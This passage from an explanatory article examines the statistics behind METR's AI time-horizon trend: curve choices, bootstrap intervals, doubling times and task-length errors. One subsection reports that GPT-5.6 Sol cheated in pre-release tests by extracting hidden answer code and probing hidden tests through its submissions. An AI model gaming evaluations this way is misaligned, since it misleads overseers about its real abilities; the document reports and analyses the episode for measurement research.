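where s sets the scale, and it becomes Ord's curve when k = 1. The ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon would then be 3.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted Weibull curve gives a ratio of about 10, which implies that k is about 0.5. In other words, the failure rate per minute falls steeply as tasks get longer.

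Ord had anticipated one possible reason, that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, so the long tasks a model completes tend to be the easier ones. A mixture of tasks would then show a falling failure rate even if the rate were constant within each task. Failures on very short tasks also lower k. The result is therefore evidence against using Ord's curve to predict the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon, but it does not rule out his explanation of why models fail.

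Ord also noticed that people's success rate falls more slowly with task length than his curve predicts. The baseliners had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of completing a 12-hour task. (Ord gives 6%, apparently because he halved the chance at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) The baseliners' actual success rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

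### Letting difficulty bend

The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, except that difficulty can never decrease as human time increases. All 26 models share f and β. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why the splines did not predict better than the logistic curve.

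This spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where they find that difficulty hardly rises with task length. In that range, a small gain in ability therefore produces a large jump in the horizon. They estimate that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length.

Their second version is closer to IRT. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length suggests, and lets tasks in one family share part of that difference. It also allows for repeated attempts having the same result. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of how well they predicted results for task families left out of the fit.

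Most of the improvement is for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their horizons move outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the logistic curve nearly coincide, so the analysis adds little evidence about how long the newest horizons are. The flat stretch is also no evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours, where the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen too. METR would need longer tasks to find out.

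Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with α, their estimate of each model's ability, after putting it on the same scale. METR's horizons agree almost perfectly with α (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they agree with the spline's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's figures may be a good measure of ability even where they are not accurate time horizons. If so, a published 10-minute horizon for an older model is useful for ranking it against others, but the model may not have been able to do half of all 10-minute tasks.

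### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Each curve is fitted to a model's passes and failures, which depend on how METR scores cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Its standard rule is to mark these attempts as failures.

The rule mattered a great deal when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

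| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, whereas the choice of curve for Claude Opus 4.6 changes the result by a factor of about 1.5.

For example, in the suite with two task lengths, the model passed 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 30% at four-hour tasks. Suppose that, out of every ten attempts at the four-hour tasks, it passed three without cheating, cheated in four and failed three. If the cheating attempts count as failures, the horizon is still 111 minutes. Discarding them leaves three passes out of six, so the horizon is four hours. Counting them as successes gives a pass rate of 70% and a horizon of 23 hours, almost six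 times the length of the longest task. The pass rate is then above 50% at both lengths, so the horizon comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

Each of the three rules can bias the estimate. An attempt that ends in cheating does not show that the model could do the task, so counting it as a success overstates what METR has measured. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids bias only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

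METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR detects, since undetected cheating counts as success.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If an analyst chose the 11.3-hour figure because it looked plausible and then used it to test the trend, the test would be partly circular. It is safer to apply the same scoring rule to every model and to check how far the trend moves when GPT-5.6 Sol is left out.

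## Putting confidence intervals on horizons and doubling times

A fitted curve gives a single number for a model's horizon, but another set of tasks would have given a different number. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how much the number would vary.

### One draw of the bootstrap

For one model on TH1.1, a single draw works like this:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79, putting each back after drawing it. On average about 50 different families come up, some of them several times, and 29 do not come up at all.
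2. Within each family drawn, draw as many tasks as the family has, again with replacement. A family of four might supply its first task twice and its third and fourth once each.
3. For each task drawn, draw as many attempts as the model made. Six passes out of eight might become five or seven.
4. Recalculate the family weights, refit the logistic curve and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 draws, each of which gave a horizon. When the horizons are sorted from shortest to longest, the 95% interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th.

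Families are redrawn first so that near-copies of a task do not count as separate evidence, which would make the interval too narrow. For example, if results within a family of 16 tasks have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as uncertain as the average of two unrelated tasks. Redrawing attempts probably widens the interval least, since a model usually gets the same result each time it tries a task. Adding families therefore narrows the interval more than adding attempts does.

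The example suite from the previous section shows how redrawing tasks produces an interval. The model passed 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 30% at four-hour tasks, which gave a horizon of 111 minutes. Suppose there are 20 unrelated four-hour tasks, the model always passes six and always fails the other 14, and the 15-minute results stay fixed. In the middle 95% of draws, the model passes between 2 and 10 of the 20 tasks drawn. The refitted horizon is one hour with 2 passes and four hours with 10, so the interval is roughly a factor of two either way. METR says its own intervals are often about that wide.

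### The interval for the doubling time

The same draws can give an interval for the doubling time. For each draw, the analyst refits every model's horizon, fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons and records the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues used this method to get their interval of 166 to 240 days around the estimate of 207.

When calculating an interval for a trend, all the models have to share each draw of the data. Separate draws could give one model an easy set of tasks and the next a hard one, which cannot happen when every model attempts the same suite. METR redraws the data separately for each model when it calculates intervals for single horizons, which is fine for that purpose.

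The slope is more certain than any single horizon because the models share most of their errors. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to tasks that take people the same amount of time but vary widely in difficulty for AI. The models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

The formula for a least-squares slope shows why a shared error drops out. If model j came out at time t_j with horizon h_j, and t̄ is the average release date, then

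slope = Σ (t_j − t̄) log₂ h_j / Σ (t_j − t̄)²

If a draw multiplies every horizon by the same factor, it adds the same constant c to every log₂ h_j. This changes the numerator by c × Σ (t_j − t̄), which is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The line therefore moves up or down, but its slope stays the same.

When the doubling time is estimated from GPT-2 and o3 alone, doubling both models' horizons leaves it at 193 days, but doubling only o3's shortens it to 177 days.

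In practice, the errors in different models' horizons are only partly shared. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks that take seconds, while the horizons of recent models depend much more on tasks that take hours. A draw with unusually easy long tasks therefore raises the recent end of the line and leaves the early end where it was. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 12 frontier models in the 2025 paper had its own independent error, with a 95% interval of a factor of two either way. If their release dates were evenly spread, the interval for the doubling time would be about 190 to 228 days, which is narrower than the published one. The published interval is probably wider both because some of the early horizons are much less certain than a factor of two and because errors shared by models of similar ability tilt the line.

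### Comparing models and suites

Shared errors also affect comparisons between models. On TH1.1, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes (170 to 729). The intervals overlap a great deal, but it may still be possible to rank the two models because both attempted the same tasks. To rank them, an analyst should calculate the ratio of the two horizons within each draw and take the middle 95% of the ratios.

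When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it similarly compared scores task by task instead of comparing horizon intervals. The bootstrap intervals include the effect of redrawing tasks, so they overstate how much a result should change when the tasks stay the same.

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 is an imperfect test of the intervals. METR reported that the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. Of the seven models it listed with figures from both suites, the only exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes was below its TH1 interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), just inside the old interval.

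These changes are larger than they look, because the two task sets overlap. The intervals describe how much the results might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1, some with revisions by METR. With so much overlap, the results should have moved less than the intervals allow. This supports METR's view that the added tasks have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, which resampling the old tasks could not have revealed.

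### The edge of the suite

The intervals become lopsided when a model's horizon nears or exceeds the length of the longest tasks. In the suite with two task lengths, suppose a stronger model passes 12 of the 20 four-hour tasks instead of six, and still passes 90% of the short ones. Its horizon is 7.5 hours, and the bootstrap interval runs from 2.6 hours to about 460. In some draws the model passes 16 of the 20 four-hour tasks. The fitted curve is then nearly flat and does not fall to 50% until far beyond four hours, where there are no results to constrain it.

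The real suite has tasks of up to 30 hours, so the effect is usually weaker, but the pattern is the same:

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.4 |
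| Claude Mythos Preview, TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at most 3.4 | at least 1.9 |

Doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more nearly halved the ratio of the confidence interval's upper end to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio grew again with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks later. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

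Lee therefore doubted whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days would predict a horizon of 6.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and one of 89 days would predict 9.4 hours. Both are below the estimate of 12 hours but well inside its confidence interval. One new model at the edge of the suite isn't enough to distinguish between two growth rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

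METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Claude Opus 4.6's, but this is weak evidence of a better measurement, because a model that fails fewer easy tasks gets a steeper curve. In the draws where the model does well, a steeper curve extends less far past the longest tasks. For a trend line, it is safer to treat 16 hours as a lower bound on Mythos Preview's horizon. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it was still the last model on the chart in October 2026.

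Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% success, and even more at 95%. He is right that 80% horizons are further from the suite's upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes, and the suite can still reveal failures on tasks of that length. But a few failures on very easy tasks can shorten the 80% horizon considerably.

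Longer tasks would fix the problem, but they would be expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

### Few tasks near the horizon

An interval can also be wide in the middle of the suite's range. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* criticised METR's chart for relying on only 14 tasks that take between one and four hours. If a model passed half of those tasks and an analyst had no other data, the standard error of its pass rate would be 13 percentage points. At a slope of 0.8, an error of that size would change the horizon by about a factor of two.

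METR also fits its curve to the other 156 tasks, so the 14 alone do not determine the horizon. But the horizons were still imprecise. One commenter on the post cited Claude Opus 4.5's interval on TH1 and said there was too little data for reliable conclusions. Another replied that many curves fit the data reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. This defends the trend well, but it does not make any single horizon more certain.

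The post also suggests that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. The bootstrap would probably not reveal this. If such tasks are common at the lengths that matter, most draws will include several of them, and the model will do well in almost every draw. The interval would then be centred on a horizon too long for other kinds of work.

### What the interval leaves out

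METR's confidence intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source. METR calculates them as if each task's length were known exactly, and takes the curve and the list of models as given. It has measured the effect of several of these assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how uncertainty about human times affects both horizons and doubling times.

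| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for random error in task lengths | about 30% shorter for the strongest models (possibly 0% to 60%) | not given | METR |
| Shift human times by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | under 10% | ErnestScribbler |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer | under 10% | ErnestScribbler |
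| Remove public tasks | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, within 5% to 10% for most models | not given | METR |
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter for recent models | not given | METR |

The errors do not all go in the same direction, so an analyst cannot simply add them up.

### Errors in task length

METR's correction for random error in task lengths works by adding more of it and extrapolating back. For each level of extra noise, METR made 200 altered copies of the data. It gave tasks with only an estimated length more noise than tasks that people had completed, and it left the SWAA tasks alone. Then it refitted the horizons and summarised the results with

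horizon with extra noise / original horizon = e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of extra noise and λ = 1 means as much again as the data already contain. Noise-free data would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the original one times e^(−b). For Claude Opus 4.6, b comes to about 0.45. Adding the same amount of noise again would raise its horizon from 12 hours to about 19 on average, and taking the existing noise away would lower it to 7.6.

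In METR's simpler test, which capped task lengths at eight hours, some models still had horizons above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that the long horizons are not caused by badly overestimating the lengths of long tasks.

METR estimates that noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Noise therefore raises the recent end of the trend line more than the rest, which makes growth look slightly too fast.

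When ErnestScribbler let the human times vary within each calculation, according to how many people had succeeded at a task and whether its length was only an estimate, the intervals for horizons widened by just 14%, because random errors in separate tasks partly cancel. A systematic error affects all the human times, so it does not cancel. If it were as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's, it would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, close to the 2.2 implied by METR's own measurement of that spread. The slope would hardly change, because the factor is about the same for every horizon.

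Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the re-analysis. The post is unreviewed and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the result is what one would expect if most of the timing error is shared. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another re-analysis, also treats human times as known, and its author accepts that this makes its intervals too narrow.

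ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the doubling time, and asked METR for the necessary data. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short. Suppose the recorded lengths are right for one-minute tasks but only half the true length for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Each recorded doubling would then be 1.11 true doublings, so a measured doubling time of 207 days would really be 186. The bootstrap would not reveal that the growth rate had been underestimated.

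### The choice of models

Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time does not include the effect of resampling the models, which they did in a separate check on their forecast. They also had little confidence in the trend since 2024 because it included only seven frontier models. METR's January 2026 table gives no interval for that trend on either TH1 or TH1.1.

Six of the horizons that METR published for TH1.1 are enough to see how much one model can matter:

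| Model | Release date | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 112 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 151 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 136 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 138 |

The line through all six models gives a doubling time of 137 days, close to METR's 131 for its larger set. Leaving out any one of the four newer models changes it by at most three days. Leaving out one of the two GPT-4 versions changes it by 14 or 25 days, depending on which. These are the only early models in the set, and they have almost the same horizon although they came out eight months apart. METR's larger set should be less sensitive, but an analyst can easily repeat this check and should examine the oldest models as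 closely as the newest.

The fitted rate is less sensitive to an error in the newest horizon. Shortening Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30%, about the size of METR's correction for noise in the strongest models, lengthens the doubling time from the line fitted to six models from 137 days to 142.

### Public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. If a developer had trained a model on them, its measured horizon would be too long. METR therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

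Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| Write fast model-running code for programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a scrambled embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks reward making something run faster or score higher, and the model seems especially good at that kind of work. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect one horizon.

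If METR is right, the interval already covers most of this uncertainty, because many draws leave out some of the RE-Bench tasks. The shorter horizon is inside the range of 5 to 66 hours. But when METR used only private tasks and corrected for noise in their lengths, the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the interval. The upper end of the published interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore deserves less weight than the lower end.

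## Choosing the period and the curve for the horizon trend

METR's published doubling times for the 50% time horizon range from 89 to 207 days. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons each time, so most of the difference comes from the years the line covers and the tasks used to measure the horizons. An analyst also has to decide whether a straight line is the right curve.

### Doubling times by period and suite

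In January 2026, METR compared trends on its old and new task suites. The first row below is from Kwa and colleagues' original paper. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models in the line | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 (166–240) | |
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 | 89 |

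The drop from 207 to 196 days on TH1 probably comes from the models that METR added during 2025, most of which were above the old line.

The 196-day doubling time for TH1.1 combines horizons measured on the new suite with some kept from TH1. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer public, some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR kept the TH1 horizons for those three.

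People sometimes quote the doubling time for one period as if it applied to another. METR's original plot covered 2019 to 2025 and showed horizons doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America reports that the plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure for models since 2023 on TH1.1.

The columns of the table show the effect of the period. On TH1, starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44%, from 196 to 109 days. The rows show the effect of switching to the new tasks, which shortens it by another 19%, to 89 days. For a line that starts in 2023, the tasks matter more than the period, since the later start shortens the doubling time by 16% and the new tasks shorten it by a further 21%.

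All the January figures predate METR's correction of its regularization error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the horizons of the newest models fell by 20% and those of the oldest models in the fit did not change, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 92.

### What the new tasks changed

METR used somewhat different models for the two columns, so part of the gap between 165 and 131 days might have nothing to do with the tasks. Six models that have published horizons on both suites provide a check:

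| Model | Release date | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Fitted TH1.1 line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 78 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 309 |

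A line through these six models gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1 and 137 days on TH1.1. This 20% drop is almost as large as the one METR found. Because both fits use the same models, the drop must come from the new measurements rather than the choice of models.

Nearly three quarters of the change in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%. The rest comes from the newer models, whose horizons rose. So growth since 2023 looks faster on TH1.1 mainly because METR now considers the 2023 models weaker.

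Those two horizons are also among the least certain, because both fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. A trend line that begins in 2023 therefore starts where the scale is least reliable.

The revision also makes growth look less steady. With GPT-4 as the dividing point, the average doubling times on either side are:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
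|---|---|---|
| With TH1 horizons | 203 days | 172 days |
| With TH1.1 horizons from GPT-4 on | 222 days | 151 days |

The number of doublings per year was 18% higher after GPT-4 than before it on TH1, and 47% higher on TH1.1. An analyst who had only the TH1 results could reasonably draw one straight line through the whole period.

The doubling time for the full period stayed at 196 days because GPT-4 is near the middle of that period, where a point has little influence on the slope of a line. Lowering such a point mostly adds a dip. METR found that the hybrid trend was slightly less linear than the old one.

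### Starting after a flat stretch

The 89-day figure also depends on how unevenly horizons grew. In its trial of the new suite, METR measured a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That was little more than the 3.5 minutes the first version of GPT-4 had reached 14 months earlier. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons grew 64-fold in 560 days, doubling every 93 days.

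A line that starts in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days because it covers both this fast growth and the slow growth before it, which a line that starts in 2024 leaves out.

The best starting date depends on whether something changed for good in 2024. If progress tends to come in bursts after pauses, an earlier start gives a better guide to later growth because it averages over both. But if the change was lasting, models from before 2024 should be left out, since they came from a process that has ended. The argument for a lasting change is that developers learned to train reasoning models around then, which made extra post-training much more worthwhile. The doubling time since 2024 can't by itself show that the change was lasting, because a temporary burst would produce the same number.

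In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this uncertainty affected her January 2026 forecast of the best horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. The next month, METR already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

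### Pairs of models and fitted lines

It is tempting to calculate the current growth rate from two recent models. For any pair,

doubling time = days between releases / log₂ (later horizon / earlier horizon)

The TH1.1 horizons of the six models give very different answers depending on the starting point:

| From | To | Days | Doublings | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 6.5 | 151 |
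| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.4 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 188 |

The last two rows make progress appear to slow sharply in late 2025 because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the fitted line, GPT-5 was above it, and Claude Opus 4.5 was almost exactly on it. The stronger the earlier model of a pair is for its date, the slower growth looks. GPT-4's first version was also above the line, so the pair that starts with it gives a doubling time of 151 days, compared with 137 days from the line.

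An error of a given size in one model's horizon changes the doubling time more when the two models were released close together. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were 20% longer than METR's estimate, the doubling time measured from GPT-5 would be 129 days. If it were 20% shorter, the doubling time would be 422 days. Measured from GPT-4, which was released 986 days before Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be 145 or 159 days with the same errors. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 allows for errors much larger than 20%.

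A regression over a short period is not much more reliable. The four models from 2025 give a doubling time of 120 days, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 66 to about 690 days. Excluding Claude 3.7 Sonnet raises the estimate to 158 days. The four models cannot distinguish METR's long-run trend from growth twice as fast.

### Testing for a real speed-up

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If the trend and its usual scatter had continued unchanged, about six models in a thousand would be at least that far from the trend line.

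This is good evidence that o3 was unusual, but METR could run the same test each time a new model comes out, and over ten releases the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 6%. A single high point also cannot distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth. Later models could, because their horizons would run parallel to the old trend line after a jump but rise further and further above it if growth had sped up.

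To test for faster growth, an analyst can fit a line with a bend:

log₂ h = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date and τ is the date of the bend. Horizons double every 1/b days before the bend and every 1/(b + c) days after it. If the confidence interval for c excludes zero, the growth rate probably changed. As with the doubling time, the bootstrap for this interval should use the same redrawn tasks for all the models.

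The test is much less reliable if the analyst chooses τ after looking at the chart. The steeper part of a bent line can start just after a weak model or just before a strong one, so the best of many possible dates will look impressive even in data with no real bend. If an analyst tried five dates and each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Nearby dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

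Different readers of METR's chart have placed the bend at the start of 2024, at the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, or at the release of o1 later that year. Each date gives a different growth rate after the bend.

The analyst can reduce the problem in two ways. The first is to simulate many sets of horizons from a straight line, using the real release dates and the real amount of scatter, then search each set for its best bend and count how often the fit improves as much as it does in the real data. The second is to apply the Bayesian information criterion, as with the compute trend. For the long-run TH1 trend, with its 17 record-setting models, this would also require a sizeable improvement, because the penalty for the two extra quantities, c and τ, is 2 × ln 17, or 5.7 points.

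A better test is to fix the bend in the trend first and then check it against new models. The January growth rates give different predictions for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested about four months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 8 hours, 131 days predicts about 10 hours, and 89 days predicts about 14 hours. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

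The long-run rate is just outside that interval and the two faster rates are inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 had also exceeded all three predictions. Both models were at the upper end of what the suite can measure, where errors in task length tend to make horizons too long. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month trend, but only weak evidence that the doubling time is 89 days rather than 131.

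### Exponential, linear, hyperbolic and logistic curves

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is only one of the possible shapes:

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | h = a + bt | gets longer |
| Exponential | h = a × 2^(t/D) | stays at D |
| Hyperbolic | h = a / (T − t) | halves with each doubling, so h becomes infinite at date T |
| Logistic | h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | nearly constant at first, then h levels off at L |

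According to METR, the original paper compared three of these on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves. One calculation is enough to see why. Draw each curve through GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes, and read off the horizon it gives for the release date of GPT-4:

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Horizon at GPT-4's release |
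|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| Measured on TH1 | 5.4 minutes |
| Measured on TH1.1 | 3.5 minutes |

The linear curve rises far too early. The hyperbola stays flat for far too long and then reaches infinity within a day of o3's release.

That rules out the simplest hyperbola, but milder forms of superexponential growth can stay close to an exponential for years. One option is to add a squared term to the straight line:

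log₂ h = a + bt + ct²

The doubling time at date t is then 1/(b + 2ct), which shrinks gradually if c is positive. METR's comparison did not include this kind of curve, and it ended before most of the faster growth of 2025 and 2026.

METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Under the logistic formula, a horizon at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% shorter than it would be under unlimited exponential growth. If horizons could never exceed 240 hours, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be just 38 minutes short of the exponential, and its confidence interval is 61 hours wide. The absence of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling of several weeks of work. It does count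 against a ceiling close to current horizons, because a horizon at half its ceiling would be only half as long as under exponential growth.

The shape of the trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, steady growth in models' underlying ability could make the true time horizon grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. This probably doesn't explain the bend in METR's chart. METR's published horizons follow Nguyen and Fithian's separate ability estimates almost exactly, so the bend appears in those estimates too. Horizons on TH1.1 also grew slowly in 2023, when models were inside the flat stretch, and faster after they left it, which is the opposite of what the flat stretch would produce.

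### A Bayesian comparison of the curves

An independent Bayesian re-analysis compared several shapes for the trend more formally. It estimates the horizons and the trend together instead of in METR's two stages, so uncertainty about the horizons carries through to the trend. It gives every task its own difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian do, and lets each model be stronger or weaker than the trend predicts for its release date.

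The author ran this model on the TH1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with four curves for ability over time:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons
- a quadratic curve
- a power law, which could bend either way and turned out superexponential
- a curve that levels off

All four curves fitted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Each had an average squared error of 0.067 in predicting whether an attempt would succeed, and their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by about 6 points at most.

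The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), or 131 days (113 to 155). METR's estimate for models since 2023 is also 131 days, with a slightly wider interval, so its two-stage method does not seem to distort the growth rate. Both intervals assume a straight line, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to fit.

The first version of the re-analysis left out models from before 2023. A METR researcher objected that some of the curves would not fit those models well, so the author repeated the analysis with all the data. The scores then differed by only about 3 points. However, the older models added a visible bend that no single smooth curve matched well, and the author did not fit a bent line.

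The four curves score equally, but an analyst may find some more plausible than others for reasons outside the horizon data, such as expecting a ceiling or expecting AI to speed up its own development. Anyone who forecasts from the quadratic or the power law should still present the curve as an assumption, because the alternatives fit the data about as well.

### The trend at 80% success

METR says that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. That should be true as long as the slope β of the models' logistic curves stays the same, because the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If β falls over time, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. For example, a fall from 1.0 to 0.6 would widen the gap from 2 doublings to 3.3, so the 80% horizon would grow by 1.3 fewer doublings than the 50% horizon.

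Something like this seemed to happen in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
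|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TH1 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
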